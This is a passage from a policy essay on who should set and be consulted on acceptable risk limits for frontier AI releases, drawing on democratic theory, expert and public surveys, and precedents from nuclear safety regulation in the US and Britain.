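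When the stakes are spread across many people, representatives are needed. A regulator, a legislature or a group chosen by lot can spend weeks on the question because each member acts for millions of people. Surveys can also help, since a random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points, whether the population is a million or 8 billion. Sampling works less well for software maintainers, because one of them may be the only person who understands the code that handles passwords. A random sample of 50 out of 1,000 maintainers would miss her 19 times out of 20.

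But the developer should be careful not to hear only from the maintainers. They have the most to gain from turning up, so they will, and the developer could easily mistake their 1% of the stakes for the whole. If the maintainers ask for a year when three months would be enough, somebody needs to object on behalf of the people waiting for the model.

The average of 0.001 can also include people with as much to lose as any maintainer. Suppose the software runs hospital equipment, and in an attack 80,000 patients would lose 100 units each, while nobody else outside the first two groups would lose anything. The total is still 8 million and the average 0.001. If the attackers could strike any hospital in the world and everyone is equally likely to be a patient there, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a victim, and representation is the best anyone can offer. If only a few known hospitals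 use the equipment, the developer can consult them directly. A developer should check how a group's stakes are distributed before calling them diffuse.

### When nobody can measure the stakes

No survey could measure a stake of 0.001 accurately, and the totals are very sensitive to errors in it. If the true stake is 0.0001, the distant people's total falls to 800,000, which is less than the users' total. If it is 0.00001, their total is 80,000, less than even the maintainers' total. Comparisons between individuals are much less sensitive to such errors. If each distant person's stake were a thousand times what the table shows, a maintainer's stake would still be 100 times theirs. Rough estimates are therefore good enough to justify interviewing the maintainers, but far too unreliable for a weighted vote.

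Some stakes may not be comparable. A maintainer may lose his reputation, a patient may lose her life, and a distant person may have to wait for a slightly better search tool. Someone who believes that no number of better search tools can outweigh a life will reject ranking groups by their total stakes, because adding up stakes assumes that enough small gains can outweigh any loss. She can still compare people who face the same kind of loss, and she can insist that the developer hear from anyone who might lose their life or livelihood before it hears from people who would only be inconvenienced. But she has no formula for weighing one group's answers against another's, so whoever runs the consultation will have to use judgement, and a developer consulting on its own release has an interest in the result.

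Himmelreich would leave much more of the work to government. He argues that broad public participation in AI duplicates existing governance and takes so many resources that it creates new injustices. He would rather make the executive and administrative branches of government more democratic. The example supports his point about resources, at least for the 8 billion. But his observation that the society AI affects is global weakens his complaint about duplication. An American can help elect the people who oversee American regulators, but a Kenyan with the same stake cannot, so consulting her would not duplicate anything she already has. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject the sceptical case more generally and class eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions.

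### Should employees come before outsiders?

A developer's own staff are few, well informed and easy to find. There is also a philosophical argument that a company owes outsiders some voice, but less than it owes its employees. On this view, employees have a claim under all three rival principles of democratic theory, because the company's decisions affect their interests, they take orders from its managers, and they share a culture with one another. A release affects outsiders' interests too, but they don't meet the other two tests. Outsiders may still improve a decision, but a company can learn from them without giving them equal power, for example by inviting them to try early versions of a product.

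People who argue this way also think that calls for wider participation are either trivial or excessive. Companies that run product trials already give outsiders some input, and giving them an equal say would require explaining why they should have the same standing as members.

This leaves out most of Arnstein's ladder, including the steps between a product trial and an equal vote. A developer could answer outsiders' advice in writing, give them seats on a safety committee, or let them demand a delay. Each would be a real change without making outsiders equal to employees in running the company.

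Counting how many principles a group satisfies is also a poor way to rank its claims, because the reason for a claim limits what the claim covers. An engineer whose manager can order her to work on a dangerous model has a strong claim to a say in when she may refuse, but her manager's power over her gives her no special claim to decide how much risk a distant town should bear. A company's shared culture may help its staff agree, but it may also lead them all to underestimate the same danger. The engineer can resign, though she may lose a lot by doing so, while the town's residents have no similar way to escape an epidemic.

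The case for giving employees priority is much stronger for everyday research decisions, such as which experiment to run next, which don't need a public hearing. It is weakest for risk thresholds, where the main question is what risks other people should have to accept.

Some who would put employees first also recommend workplace democracy, which gives staff more power over managers. Staff might elect a works council that managers have to consult, fill seats on the company's board, as workers do in Germany, or own the company themselves. They argue that wider consultation achieves little when managers put profit first, because managers who overrule their own specialists are unlikely to defer to outsiders. By 2023, many of the biggest technology companies were calling for more democratic AI while laying off the responsible-AI teams that would probably have run the consultations.

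Staff may want profits as much as their managers do, especially if they own shares. A unanimous staff vote to release a dangerous model would make the decision look more legitimate without making anyone safer. Supporters of workplace democracy accept this, and many of them also want elected governments to control technology companies from outside.

### The employees who asked for a brake

AI employees have already asked to be heard on the public's behalf. The Hill reported on a 2024 letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of whom withheld their names. The signers wrote that without effective government oversight they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out.

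A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signatories feared that AI systems might soon do most AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this research deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Nolan's report, experts explained that no company could credibly slow down alone, since it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

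*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 are Anthropic employees and 330 are OpenAI employees. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from that evening, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

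The statement's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it, so it would be misleading to describe it as workers standing up to their bosses. Workplace democracy also could not fix the signatories' complaint, because staff who ran their company by majority vote would still have the same competitors and the same reasons to fear falling behind them.

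Several signatories wanted other people to make the decisions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI strongly agreed with his company's stated view that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace of progress. Prakash Murugesan of Meta wanted scientists, engineers and publicly accountable government leaders to set the guardrails together. William Li, also of OpenAI, wanted "the democratic engagement of international peoples" to steer AI's development. These employees were claiming a right to raise the alarm, which is much easier to defend than a right to make the decision.

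Some critics suspected the signatories of wanting rules that would protect their companies from competition, or of advertising how powerful their products were. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, replied that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can be unrepresentative. On the LinkedIn figures, about 96% of staff at the three companies had not signed. Some may have disagreed, and others may have been afraid to sign or may never have seen the statement. The list is good evidence that many insiders are worried about the speed of AI research, but it provides little evidence of what hospital administrators or translators want done about it.

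### Can imagined consent replace asking people?

A developer cannot interview 8 billion people, or anyone not yet born, but it might try to work out what they would agree to. One method comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. The rules would be fair because nobody could favour themselves. Rawls predicted that people would choose rules that put the worst-off first.

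Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil of ignorance with 2,508 online participants across five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were computer bots, but the researchers told participants this beforehand only in the fourth study. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. The first rule sent help to the richer fields, because harvesting was easier there. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while those behind the veil found out afterwards.

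| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times higher |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times higher |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a real-time game | 2.2 times higher |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times higher |
| 5 | 235 | Rules had only the names "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

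If half of a group would otherwise choose to help the worst-off, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise that share to about 72%. The first study's estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to gain by switching rules, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil had no such effect on participants who had chosen the largest harvest. When they stood to gain by switching, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their rule.

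Judging by their explanations, participants seemed to care more about fairness than caution. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. In the fourth study, however, participants still favoured the worst-off when they knew that the other players were bots, which could not benefit. Some may have been following a habit of fairness without thinking much about whom it would help.

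These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a fair general principle, but they are not enough to decide whether to release a model. Participants chose between two rules, and the researchers suggest testing mixed ones, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximizing the total. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom. They also knew which fields were poor, whereas a developer with a dangerous model may not know who the worst-off will be. They could be patients in a hospital that attackers shut down, or patients waiting for a drug that the model would help to discover, so "help the worst-off" would not settle whether to release the model.

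The fifth study also shows why it matters who writes the question. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with neutral labels. They think people need a proper description to reason morally, which is plausible, but the word "disadvantaged" may also have nudged participants towards one answer. With only 235 participants, the study could have missed a smaller effect, so it does not show that the effect depended entirely on the wording. Still, a developer that wrote its own descriptions could influence the consent it reported.

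More basically, the veil removes the knowledge that often makes people worth consulting. The maintainers can help because they know their own position, including which repairs will take three months, and behind the veil they would have to forget it. The textbook chapter *Unit 5: Justice* accepts that the veil on its own leads us to ignore too much of the real world, but defends looking at justice from other points of view because our own concerns can bias us. It seems reasonable, then, for a panel to use the veil to test a proposed threshold for favouritism after hearing from the people most exposed.

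The veil of ignorance also doesn't avoid the dispute over whose decisions people should have a say in. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls's readers disagree about whether his principles of justice apply to private companies. Some apply them only to institutions with legal power to coerce, while others include companies whose effects are profound enough. This is much the same dispute as the one between the all-subjected and all-affected principles.

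Weidinger and Gabriel themselves told Nautilus that such experiments cannot determine the principles for AI on their own, and that determining them requires democratically legitimate methods. Even if a person would have agreed to a risk, she has not actually done so, and if she is alive, someone can ask her or her representative.

Nobody can ask future people what they want, so a trustee has to imagine it. She might ask which rule people would choose if they did not know which generation they would be born into. Giving her votes in proportion to future people's stakes would be dangerous. Ten future generations of 8 billion people, each person with a stake of 0.001, would add 80 million to the invented example, almost nine times the total for everyone alive, and no future person could correct her if she guessed wrong. She has a stronger case when she objects to a release that could do permanent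 damage, because later generations could not undo the damage but could still release a model that had been held back.

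## Should experts or the public judge how much risk is acceptable?

In an interview with Politico in October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described how much risk he considers acceptable. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* gives a slightly different version, which adds "people having the agency" to the benefits. He said he would not give up those benefits for a promise of no scams and no major hacks, but he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

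A year earlier, Altman had said that he expected "some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology" (Çıtak, *Sam Altman*, 2025). Events can prove that forecast right or wrong, but no test of a model could refute the value judgement that the world should accept the bad things. Altman did support that judgement with another forecast, that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He is in a good position to make that forecast, although his company gains if people believe it. But even if the good outweighs the bad by a thousand to one, most of the good could go to people in rich countries and most of the bad to pensioners who lose their savings to fraud. Somebody would still have to decide whether that was fair, and knowing a lot about AI would be little help.

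Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians* reports that JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, objected to Altman deciding which bad things humanity has to accept. Senator Bernie Sanders asked which ones Altman meant, and suggested tens of millions of lost jobs, mass surveillance and mass extinction, among others. Including extinction was unfair, since Altman had ruled out catastrophes, but Altman had not said how many scams or hacks would be too many.

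Altman also makes a democratic argument. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he warned in August that a handful of companies might end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* says he supports tougher rules in some areas but prefers a lighter touch where rules would keep capable tools from people. Wide access gives people control over how they use AI, but not over how a stranger uses it, for example to target their bank account.

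### The case for experts

Experts have to estimate the risk, because most people cannot tell from a test result how much a model would help someone make a weapon. Experts also know what meeting a limit would require. Someone without that knowledge may choose a limit that no useful model could meet, or one so loose that it changes nothing.

Experts can also treat different dangers consistently. In an invented example, a developer has $10 million to spend on safeguards. Spending it on preventing biological attacks would prevent two expected deaths a year, while spending it on protecting hospitals from hackers would prevent ten. If the developer chooses the first because pathogens frighten its customers more, eight more people will die each year on average. Koessler and colleagues count consistency among the main advantages of risk thresholds, since a company can measure every danger in the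 same unit, such as expected deaths. But they concede that a company could get this advantage from the estimates alone, without setting any limit. Consistency is therefore a reason for someone competent to estimate every risk in the same way, but not a reason for experts to decide how much risk to allow.

The third argument is that experts are harder to frighten. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by how risky they were. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. A group of risk experts put it twentieth and motor vehicles first. The League's members estimated that nuclear power killed very few people in an average year, but they were worried about a disaster. Some of them may have overestimated the chance of one, and an expert could have corrected that. Others may have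 believed, without being mistaken, that a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, as the Dutch nuclear limit also implies.

In the week after an attack, panic may still lead people to demand a limit that they would find absurd a year later. Koessler and colleagues worry about the opposite failure in companies, which have strong incentives to judge whatever risk they have just measured acceptable. Setting the limit in advance helps with both problems, whoever sets it.

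### The case for the public

The strongest argument for letting the public judge is that the public bears the risk. Someone who profits from a gamble and can pass the losses to others will gamble too much, even if he is honest and well informed. Experts on frontier AI face this temptation more than most because so many of them work for the developers. A university virologist has less to gain, but if she is wrong about the pathogen, the town in the earlier example will suffer and she probably will not.

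Experts also disagree, sometimes enormously. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Many other AI researchers think the chance is tiny. A government that left the decision to experts would first have to choose which experts, and that choice would largely determine the outcome.

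Outsiders also know things that experts miss, as Denver residents did about their shopkeepers. Experts building a risk model might assume that hospitals install a security update within a week, even though some hospitals cannot switch off the machines that need it.

The usual objection, that the public does not understand the technology, is a good reason not to have them estimate the risk, but a weaker reason not to have them set the acceptable limit. To set a limit, a person needs to understand the result of the analysis but not how the analysts reached it, much as a juror can decide whether a surgeon was negligent after hearing other surgeons explain the operation. A stronger objection is that people have little feeling for small probabilities. Most of us react to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million in about the same way, though the first is a hundred times larger. Organisers can offer comparisons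 with familiar risks, or give a group of citizens several days and some good teachers, but a quick answer on a website deserves much less trust.

### Must everyone at risk agree?

Cost-benefit analysts add up an activity's gains and losses and recommend it if the total is positive, even if the people it endangers get nothing from it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this ignores who is imposing the risk on whom. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) and later work, he starts from a presumption that each person has a right not to have others put her in danger. He argues that anyone who wants to endanger her owes her a reason that takes her own position into account.

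The simplest justification for exposing someone to a risk would be that they agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues list consent among the criteria an organisation can use for accepting a risk, alongside using the best available technology. Surgeons rely on consent every day, but a surgeon needs it from only one patient. Suppose that each resident of a town of 100,000 is independently 99.99% likely to agree to the release of a model. The chance that all of them agree is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A developer that needed everyone's consent would almost never get it, even though only about ten residents would be expected to refuse.

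The same rule would forbid many ordinary activities. Driving through a town puts pedestrians at slight risk, and going to work with a cold puts colleagues at slight risk. The rule might even forbid withholding the model, if patients who needed a drug it could help discover did not consent to wait. Many philosophers would say that withholding help from someone is different from endangering them, but that distinction would only exempt inaction from the rule.

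Hansson therefore allows other considerations to override the right. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test, because a pedestrian endangered by other people's cars also relies on buses, deliveries and ambulances, and may drive a car herself. Releasing a model would fail if it endangered a town where hardly anyone used the model or gained from it. The developer might then pass by reducing the risk, or by paying to protect the town's hospitals and giving the residents something they value.

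The meaning of "advantage" is unclear here. Suppose AI brings each customer $1,000 a year and brings a woman in the town $1, while exposing her to a risk that she would pay 50 cents to avoid. She is better off with AI, but she might reasonably call the arrangement unfair. Hansson's fairness requirement is meant to address this, but it does not specify how equal the gains must be. It is also unclear how much the "system" includes. A developer would like to count the whole AI industry, because if AI as a whole benefits nearly everybody, almost any single release can pass as part of it. Few releases would pass if judged alone, because a single model seldom benefits everyone it endangers.

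Barbara Fried, an American legal scholar, has a more general objection to theories that do not allow adding up gains and losses across different people. Any useful activity will eventually kill someone if enough people do it. Anyone who holds such a theory must either forbid the activity or decide how much care is enough, and it is difficult to see how they could decide that without weighing total losses against total gains.

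Philosophers also disagree about whether a risk has to be justifiable to people before its outcome is known or afterward. Before the release, each resident faces a yearly risk of 1 in a million and might gain enough to make that risk worth taking. After an attack, 1,000 residents are dead, and nobody could tell their families that the risk was worth it for them. A vaccine that saves thousands of people and kills one or two is easy to defend from the earlier point of view, but those who judge from the later one find it much harder to defend and may have to forbid it.

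Because of these objections, Hansson's test cannot produce a number for a safety framework, but it does give a regulator a reason to reject a release that looks good only when everyone's risks and benefits are added together. Applying the test requires finding out what the people at risk would count as an advantage, which usually means asking them or someone who speaks for them. This is a reason to consult the residents, but it does not give each of them a veto.

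### Experts estimate and regulators decide

Koessler and colleagues would have experts estimate the risk and regulators set the limit. Until regulators do so, companies would experiment with their own limits. They suggest that regulators could consult the public when setting a limit, and that a company whose model exceeds it might need the regulator's permission to go ahead. Siméon Campos and colleagues propose a similar division between experts and regulators in their work on managing the risks of frontier AI.

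A resident of the town never chose the virologist or Altman, but she may have helped elect the legislature that created the regulator, and she can help replace that legislature. The regulator can employ its own virologists and send someone to the town to listen to residents. This avoids the worst features of both rule by experts and a referendum on pathogens.

Leaving this decision to regulators also assumes a great deal about them. A legislature that tells an agency to keep AI "safe" has not said whether it means a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion, so the officials who pick the number are making a value judgement that voters have not seen. These officials are also experts, and may share other experts' blind spots. If they depend on developers for information, or hope to work for them later, they may share the developers' interests too. And an American regulator answers to American voters,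 not to people affected in other countries, such as those at a hospital in Nairobi.

The proposal also needs a regulator with the power to act. The Daily Beast reports that Donald Trump's September 2026 White House meeting with technology executives, whom he had summoned, produced a voluntary agreement for companies to police themselves. A company that follows such an agreement still sets its own limits.

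Even a good regulator's limits leave some value judgements to others. Many regulators set two limits, forbidding any risk above the higher one and generally accepting any risk below the lower one. For a risk in between, the company must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues note that critics find this standard vague. It also leaves engineers and lawyers to decide, case by case, how much money a slightly smaller chance of somebody's death is worth. The public will not know whether they decide well unless the regulator makes them publish their reasons.

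So the case for letting regulators set the limit depends on how much authority they have to decide for the people at risk. If a legislature has debated the limit and those people can vote, a regulator may need only a modest consultation to check that it has missed nothing. It has much less authority, and more reason to consult, if its mandate is vague or the people at risk live abroad.

### What experts think

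Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should decide in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In September and October 2024 they invited 268 members of the OECD's own network of AI advisers and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of the 379 (43.8%) took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

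Among respondents who described themselves, 25.9% worked in academia, 24.1% in the public sector, 21.6% in the private sector and 20.7% in civil society. Of these respondents, 64.7% were men, and about 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France. Every question was optional, and only 124 to 128 people answered the questions about who should decide.

| Question | Answer | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
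| Who should set thresholds? | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| | AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Who should give input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| | Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| | Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
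| | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |

Respondents most clearly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone, which got the lowest score of all 98 statements. They supported panels more mildly, at roughly "somewhat agree". The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, but someone would still have to choose the members and decide what happens when they disagree. Schuett and colleagues call for a structured process for creating the panels.

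The scores give little evidence about whether experts would accept a regulator that consults widely and keeps the final decision, because none of the five options describes that arrangement. An expert who favors it could have disagreed that governments should set thresholds "solely" and also approved of panels. The score for governments alone therefore counts less against Koessler and colleagues than it first appears to.

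Experts wanted to hear from the public, but less than from any other group. Some explained that people without technical knowledge, including those most at risk, might have little useful to contribute. That may be true of compute thresholds, which raise mainly technical questions, but it is less convincing for risk thresholds. The two questions in the table were about thresholds in general, so experts could not show whether they would consult the public on one kind and not another. It is also not very surprising that a group with so many academics scored academic input highest.

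The experts acknowledged that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds. That statement scored 1.54, the second-highest of all, and the worry that companies may play down risks scored 1.44. The experts' answers also varied with where they worked. Those in the private sector averaged 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else averaged 1.33. On using compute thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, the averages were −0.17 and 0.79. Schuett and colleagues warn that the sample was small and unbalanced, so the exact gaps may not be reliable. Even so, anyone who assembles a panel of experts should ask who employs them.

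Many of the invited experts did not reply, and a different group might have answered differently. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have suggested to participants that thresholds are. They describe their results as suggestive rather than authoritative.

The same project included a public consultation, which was open to anyone from 26 July to 1 October 2024 and drew 45 participants. The organisers advertised it through a blog post, emails and LinkedIn, and people had to log in to comment. At least three participants had also taken part in the expert survey. OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* lists the six questions, the first of which asks what publications people have found useful on AI risk thresholds. Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, nearly half of them academic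 papers, which suggests that few were new to the subject. Twelve stressed the need for expert assessment when setting thresholds, and eight stressed the need for public consultation.

None of the consultation's six questions was about how much risk people would accept or what they would want in return. The consultation collected some useful technical comments, including many warnings that compute is a poor measure of risk, but it is very weak evidence of what the public thinks.

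### Wanting rules and wanting to be asked

Polls reach people who are unlikely to comment on an OECD website. Social Europe (2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 rich countries. The fieldwork is dated to spring 2024 in one place and to between 2024 and 2025 in another. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents were about as willing to have AI governed above the national level as at the national level.

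The researchers also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. People wanted the strictest rules when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, somewhat looser rules when profits rose, and the loosest when new jobs appeared as well. This is some evidence that the public weighs AI's harms against its benefits rather than responding only with alarm. People also cared who benefited, since new jobs softened their views more than higher profits did.

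American polls from the autumn of 2026 show considerable worry about AI. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September. According to The Straits Times, 73% were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together, and to slow it down without stopping it.

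AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

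People's answers depend on how the question is asked, as Arnstein found with the mothers who asked for playgrounds. CBS News reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of the rest of the world first. Someone who wants both but cares more about safety could sincerely give both answers. Setting a limit on risk also means giving something up, so the forced choice is probably the better guide, but it doesn't show whether people would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 or only 1 in a million.

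These polls also don't show that people want to be consulted. Someone can want a strict regulator so that she doesn't have to think about the subject. Most airline passengers want somebody to set a very low limit on engine failures, but few would want the airline to ask them what it should be. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who told the AP he feared losing his job, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He might welcome a chance to speak to a regulator, or he might just want Congress to act. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would give up an evening to discuss a limit on risk, and whether they would accept a limit they had argued against.

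People who want someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable must trust whoever decides. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either main party is better at handling AI, and that 67% disapprove of Trump's handling of it. An American regulator would get its mandate from politicians whom many people don't trust on AI, so it might need to consult the public directly to convince people that its risk limit was fair.

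## Whom do other hazardous industries consult on acceptable risk?

Regulators of older industries have also had to set limits on deadly risks, and some consulted outsiders first. Nuclear regulators consulted people about the limit. European treaties require governments to consult the foreign neighbours of a dangerous project, and the US Food and Drug Administration consults patients about the medicines they might take. These procedures differ in whom officials ask, how early they ask, and whether the answers change the decision.

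### The American nuclear safety goals

American officials licensed nuclear reactors for years on the judgement that they posed no undue risk, without saying how much risk that allowed. Nobody could calculate it until a 1975 study supplied a method. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety philosophy better. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes what followed.

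The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, proposed trial limits in October 1980. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops for people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals for public comment in February 1982, revised them in 1983, tried them out for two years and issued the final version in August 1986.

The final goals limit a reactor's risk relative to other risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people living within 10 miles, the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. If 1 in 500 of them would otherwise die of cancer in a year, the plant should cause no more than one additional cancer death per 500,000 people that year.

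| Part of the policy | 1982 draft | 1986 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on added risk of death | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Area for the cancer limit | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Chance of a core melt | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | No figure |
| Chance of a large release of radiation | No figure | Below 1 in 1 million per reactor-year, as a guideline for staff to examine |
| Spending to prevent radiation exposure | $1,000 per person-rem (a unit of total dose) | No figure |

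The cancer limit stayed at 0.1%, but applying it to a smaller area made it stricter. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers 25 times as much land as one with a 10-mile radius. If people were spread evenly across the larger circle and all the added risk fell within 10 miles, the average added risk would be 25 times lower over the larger circle than over the smaller one.

A steering group of senior NRC staff recommended the smaller area, and the expert committee agreed. The committee also asked for the limit on large releases a few months before the NRC proposed it. It had urged the NRC to give more attention to the core-melt limit, but the NRC left that limit out of the final statement.

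Changes that came from the public are harder to identify, because the NRC's history attributes the 1983 revisions to comments from the committee, the industry and the public. One revision ended cost-benefit analysis of further improvements at plants that already met all the objectives, which plant operators had more reason to ask for than people living nearby did.

The goals also had limited legal force. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the commissioners that the 1986 statement had influenced regulatory decisions but was not a regulation. The NRC said the goals did not replace its regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licence. Behrens and Özcan therefore overstate the goals' role in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* when they say that American operators must demonstrate a core-damage risk below 1 in 10,000.

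### How an inquiry tightened a British limit

In Britain, the push for published risk limits came from a dispute over one nuclear power station, Sizewell B. The government held a public inquiry, in which an inspector hears evidence from supporters and objectors and then reports to ministers. It ran from 11 January 1983 to 7 March 1985 (Layfield, 1987, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*). The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, concluded that the public had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

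As a result, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It was written for the general public, and says that final judgements about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risk. It also distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is, whereas they tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit, and expect somebody to control it and keep reducing it where possible.

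HSE based its numbers on risks that people already took. It found that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, so it made this the limit for workers. It set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Below 1 in a million, it saw no reason to demand further spending on safety.

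This method needs no consultation because it infers what risks people would tolerate from the risks they already live with. That evidence is weak when people have little choice. A miner may take a 1 in 1,000 risk because the pit is the only employer in his town, and still think the limit should be lower.

The regulator asked for comments on the 1988 document, but only 24 organisations and individuals had responded by late July, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, agreed with its expert advisers that the proposed levels should be tolerable for the planned reactors. Outsiders had some influence within the commission, because its nine ordinary members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public.

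A second inquiry had more effect on the risk limits. Michael Barnes, a lawyer, examined the document while considering a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point in Somerset. He concluded that the risk to any member of the public should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the existing limit. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large industrial plants in general, but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. Barnes also proposed an average risk of 1 in 5,000 for workers, but HSE did not make this a standard because the average depends on which workers the operator counts.

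Barnes could question the regulator at length and propose a specific number, and the regulator answered him in print. Someone who submits a written comment can do much less. But his stricter limit was also easy for the regulator to accept, because HSE thought new stations could broadly meet it and nobody was about to propose another one. HSE estimated that most people living near a new station would face a risk of only about 1 in a million. The episode does not show that an inquiry could have won a limit that forced existing plants to close.

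The Sizewell inquiry also led to some changes in local consultation. According to Hansard (1987), the state electricity company began inviting parish councils next to its nuclear stations to nominate representatives to take part in its local consultations.

### Neighbours across a border

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty drawn up under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers projects such as nuclear power stations and large dams that may cause significant environmental harm in another country. A government considering such a project must notify the other country no later than it informs its own public. If the other country wants to take part, it receives the environmental assessment, and its residents must have an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of residents at home. The governments then consult each other about alternatives and ways to reduce the harm.

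The first government still makes the decision, but it must take due account of the comments and consultations and send the other country its reasons. The farmers downstream of the dam would get a hearing and a written answer, but they could not block the decision.

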